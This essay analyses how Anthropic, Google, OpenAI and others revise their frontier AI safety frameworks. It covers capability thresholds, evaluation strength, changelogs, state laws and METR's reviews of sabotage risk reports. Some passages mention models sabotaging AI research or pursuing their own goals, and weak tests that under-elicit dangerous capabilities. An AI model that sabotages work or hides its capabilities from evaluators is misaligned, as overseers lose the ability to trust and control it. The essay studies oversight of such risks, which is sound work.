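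A framework can't stay fixed the way a study plan can. In 2023 nobody knew what models would be able to do three years later, or which tests would still be hard for them. A company that never revised its framework would guard against the wrong dangers. But the company that revises the framework also runs the tests and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it may lose time and money if the model has.

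Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for the company to go ahead. The same two people propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as independent.

### Why finding nothing is not enough

Most researchers start from the null hypothesis that there is no effect, and if they find nothing, they have no discovery to announce. A company that tests a model for a dangerous capability and finds nothing can release the model. Starting from "no effect" would therefore reward it for running a weak test. The cautious null hypothesis is that the model has the capability, and the company needs evidence strong enough to reject it.

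Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it can complete a certain task in at least 10% of attempts, and it fails all five attempts in an evaluation. A model with a success rate of exactly 10% would fail all five 59% of the time, so the result provides almost no reassurance. It would take 29 failures in a row to bring that probability below 5%. As with non-inferiority tests, a smaller test makes the claim of safety harder to support.

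The evaluators also have to try as hard as an attacker would. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts will usually fail a single attempt, but someone who makes 20 attempts and can recognise a good answer has a 64% chance of getting one. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short of its first policy, including that some of its tests left out basic techniques, such as keeping the best of several answers.

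OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical essay on the company's 2025 revision, objects that a safety decision needs an upper bound. Evaluators can estimate one by adding a buffer to the test result for what better techniques might reveal. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a sixfold buffer, which the company dropped in 2024 because it didn't think the science of testing could support a precise figure.

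Anthropic's policy required it to show that a model was well below a threshold or else give the model stronger safeguards. In May 2025, the company applied this cautious rule to Claude Opus 4. It had not yet determined whether the model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had designed mainly to keep people from using a model to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic released the model with those safeguards and continued testing.

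This caution causes false alarms. Some harmless models get expensive protections, and the filters occasionally block legitimate questions. The problem grows as models improve, because fewer tests can show that a model is below a threshold. A company that can no longer show this has a reason to change the threshold.

### Anthropic's changelog

Anthropic records revisions in a changelog at the end of its policy. These are the main changes since 2023, with the company's reasons.

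| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A written case that a model is far enough below a threshold replaces tests specified in advance | The best tests change too often for the board to approve them beforehand |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Up to six months between full assessments, instead of three | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels |
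| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop certain insiders | Theft by these insiders adds little to the risk |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more implied promise to pause if safeguards are inadequate | A careful developer that paused alone could leave less careful ones in the lead |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research | Readers found the wording ambiguous |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review | None stated |
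| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI research | The threshold is meant to capture the start of self-reinforcing progress |

The first change in the table removed the part of the policy that most resembled pre-registration. Anthropic still had thresholds, but it could now choose the tests for each model later. It had a good reason, since a test written in 2023 could easily miss a danger nobody had foreseen. A company could keep that flexibility by registering each model's tests just before running them, even if the next model's tests were different.

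Anthropic also relaxed some requirements it had just missed. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and the new policy doubled the interval between rounds. It had not designed some of its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and the new policy dropped the buffer. The company disclosed both failures and judged that they posed minimal risk. That seems right for the three-day delay, but a requirement does not constrain a company for long if the company removes it after missing it.

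In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not done so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and objected to the suggestion that the company could change its commitments at any time, saying that changes had to go through a defined process. Anthropic also said that its current policy defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered warning tests.

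Anthropic stated plainly in the March 2025 changelog entry that it had dropped the commitment. But the summary for that date on its website includes only the commitment that replaced it, so anyone who read only the summary would have missed the removal.

### Eight days in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote about who might steal its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The ASL-3 security standard already did not require protection against theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. An employee counted as sophisticated if they had access to systems that process the weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Opus 4 and activated the standard.

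Anthropic described the revision as minor. It argued that the main danger from weapons was large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the safeguards than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. The standard also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, but for those the company worried mainly about sabotage by the model itself.

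Critics replied that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered, and that the change was large if most technical staff had that kind of access. A criminal group that takes over an employee's account gets an insider's access, so it is hard to protect a model from outsiders without also protecting it from insiders. The standard also had to last until models reached the next threshold, by which time they could be good enough at AI research to be well worth stealing.

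Anthropic's argument is convincing when applied to amateurs seeking help with a weapon, who would find it much easier to trick a chatbot than to recruit an engineer. It is weaker when applied to AI research, where a rival company or government might want the weights themselves.

The timing also raises the question of why Anthropic changed the standard. Its security may have met the new wording but not the old. Or it may have met the old standard with temporary measures that Anthropic didn't want to maintain. After the PACE trial, outsiders could calculate the recovery rate under the original definition once they had the patients' data. Nobody outside Anthropic can check its security against the old standard, because the details are secret.

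### Dropping the pause

In the October 2024 version, Anthropic called its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that language. It separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and moved the most demanding safeguards into the recommendations. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

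Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. A companion post, subtitled *A Matter of Trust*, asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, answered in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also conceded that people could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise.

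The history supports both sides. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 the company widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The promise was therefore always conditional, but it is hard to blame readers who missed the condition, because the promise was in the first sentence of the summary and the exception was in a footnote.

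Williams and Freund at first criticised version 3.0, but came to see it more favourably. They point out that if crossing a threshold has an expensive consequence, such as a pause, a company that could not afford it would be tempted to argue that its model was still below the threshold, or that rivals had already made the risk unavoidable. They prefer an honest policy to one that nobody expects the company to follow. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adopting Anthropic's new Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models every three to six months.

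Their argument about incentives is persuasive, but it supports having someone else judge whether the model crossed the threshold as much as it supports removing the consequence.

The rewrite also dropped a threshold, though this change got less attention. The threshold applied to any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, the company would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and subjective. Version 3.0 came out two weeks later with only a higher threshold.

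Anthropic had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published a report for Opus 4.6. Readers may therefore have lost little information, but they lost the threshold just when a cautious evaluator would have had to start treating it as crossed.

### A threshold met on expectation

The remaining threshold for AI research was hard to define. In version 3.0 it referred to AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the pace at which models improve or doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic chose the pace of improvement, which is harder to double because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily make models improve twice as fast.

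In the policy's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if the overall pace of progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools have made it much faster than it would otherwise be. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

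Under the July wording, the company has to "observe or expect" the doubling relative to both the rate it would otherwise predict and the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation is largely responsible.

On 9 November 2026, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced in an amended prospectus that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based the announcement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about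 where the company's research is heading.

Acting on an expectation is cautious, because a threshold that requires proof of rapid acceleration may be crossed too late for anyone to prepare. The words "or expect" had been public for four months, so Anthropic did not invent them for this announcement. The announcement is consistent with Williams and Freund's view that a company will be more candid when being candid doesn't force it to stop. But outsiders can't check what a company expects.

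It is also unclear which requirements the announcement triggered. Under the July policy, Anthropic must get an outside review if it publishes a heavily redacted Risk Report covering a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI research threshold. If the company as a whole has met the threshold but none of its models has, Anthropic could argue that it doesn't yet need the review.

### Google and OpenAI

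Google and OpenAI define their thresholds for AI research even more loosely.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Google, version 3.1 (2026) | OpenAI, 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Double the rate of AI progress, or models that could replace all the company's researchers | AI "substantially" speeds up progress compared with historical rates | Like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant |
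| Numbers | Doubling, and costs within a factor of five | None | A 2024 baseline, but no measured quantity |
| Control over changes | Board approves; changelog gives reasons | At least yearly review by unnamed "governance bodies"; short list of changes | Can relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them, but promises to say so |
| Outside review | Required for some redacted reports, or if the Trust asks | Where Google considers it appropriate | If OpenAI decides that a release warrants it |

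Pistillo (2025) reports in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that British government guidance recommends thresholds clear enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. Two people could easily disagree, for example, about whether progress had accelerated "substantially".

Google used to be more precise about what counts as substantial acceleration. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the second and third versions of Google's framework and found that the second gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Google removed that figure in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the new version in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* and wrote that Google had "sharpened" its definitions. They meant that the definitions now focused on the most serious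 threats, but they did not mention that the figure had been removed. Google's latest list of past changes describes what is new in version 3.1 but gives only dates for the earlier versions, with links to the old texts so that anyone can compare them.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses "alert thresholds", which a model is supposed to reach before it becomes dangerous. When a model reaches one, Google investigates. If Google decides the model is still far from the dangerous level, it may move the alert threshold. This is sensible if the alert went off too early, but the framework doesn't give the alert values, so outsiders can't tell how often Google moves them or how far.

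Google's threshold for accelerating AI research applies when AI "has been used" to speed up progress, so unlike Anthropic's, it can't be met before that happens. An alert might still give some warning.

A model crosses OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives "meaningful" help to novices. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this could mean helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. The essay also found that OpenAI had weakened its commitment to outside review. The company had promised that independent third parties would audit its results, but according to the essay it ignored that promise. The essay calls the new wording "weaker but more honest", much as Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's version 3.0. It welcomes OpenAI's promise that if it relaxes its safeguards because of a rival, it will stay stricter than the rival and publish information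 to support that claim.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%, so much of the gap reflects practices that at least one other company had already promised to adopt. On the criterion most relevant to a registered threshold, defining how much risk a company would accept in terms that outsiders could verify, no company scored 25% or more. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, though Anthropic has since promised to let its reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential.

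The scores measure what companies wrote down, not what they did. A company could score well by making promises it doesn't keep, or poorly while running careful tests it never describes. SaferAI also developed the standard behind the criteria, and another group might have weighted them differently. Anthropic's score is based largely on commitments it replaced in version 3.0.

The comparisons between versions are stronger evidence because readers can check the wording. For example, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments between February and August 2025. It also dropped a promise to have outside experts test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues accept that such changes may reflect what a company has learned, but outsiders can't tell without a stated reason. They contrast these changes with Anthropic's version 3.0, which came with a long public explanation.

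### What state laws require

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

These laws make it harder to do what Google did with the doubling figure, since a developer now has to justify a material change as well as publish it. But developers still choose their own thresholds, and no one has to accept the justification before the change takes effect.

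The California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A promise to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level is very hard to break, so the fines could encourage developers to write vaguely. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has published a separate framework to meet its legal obligations. If the fines apply only to that document, the company could break a promise in its better-known policy without breaking the law.

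### What METR adds

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has examined some of Anthropic's judgments using material that the public can't see. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses the company's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR the full and redacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what the public version left out. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not catch a developer trying to game the review. Its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly.

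In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR was more critical of the section on automated research, which it judged did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, wording and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to fully automate it.

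An outsider with only the published report could have suspected some of this but could not have checked it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report depended heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey data that Anthropic had only summarised. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. It did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

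METR has also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, so Anthropic is not the only one judging how much AI is speeding up its research. Where METR relies on non-public evidence, readers have to trust its interpretation, but that is still better than trusting Anthropic to assess its own models.

### How much a changelog can do

A public changelog, published with the old versions, prevents a company from denying that it made a promise. Anthropic does this well for the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of planned safety work that it introduced with version 3.0. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives each former goal's original wording and target date. In February 2026, for example, the company set a goal of becoming, by 1 January 2027, at least as good at finding ways around its safeguards as all the participants in its public reward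 programme combined. On 19 October it reported that it had met the goal on 6 October. Readers can check that the goal didn't change in the meantime, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

But Anthropic also writes the changelog and decides how to describe each change. It called the May 2025 footnote a minor revision, and its entry for version 3.0, the largest revision so far, is two sentences long with a link to an explanation. Readers can't tell from the changelog what Anthropic knew about its next model when it changed a threshold, or whether it was complying with the old one. They also may have no time to object before a change takes effect, because the policy allows Anthropic to publish a new version the same day.

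A company could remove much of the suspicion by announcing changes weeks ahead and applying both the old and new rules to any model already in training. In May 2025, Anthropic could have reported whether its security met the old footnote as well as the new one. Readers would then have known whether the company needed the change to release Opus 4 on schedule, and if it didn't, the timing would hardly have mattered.
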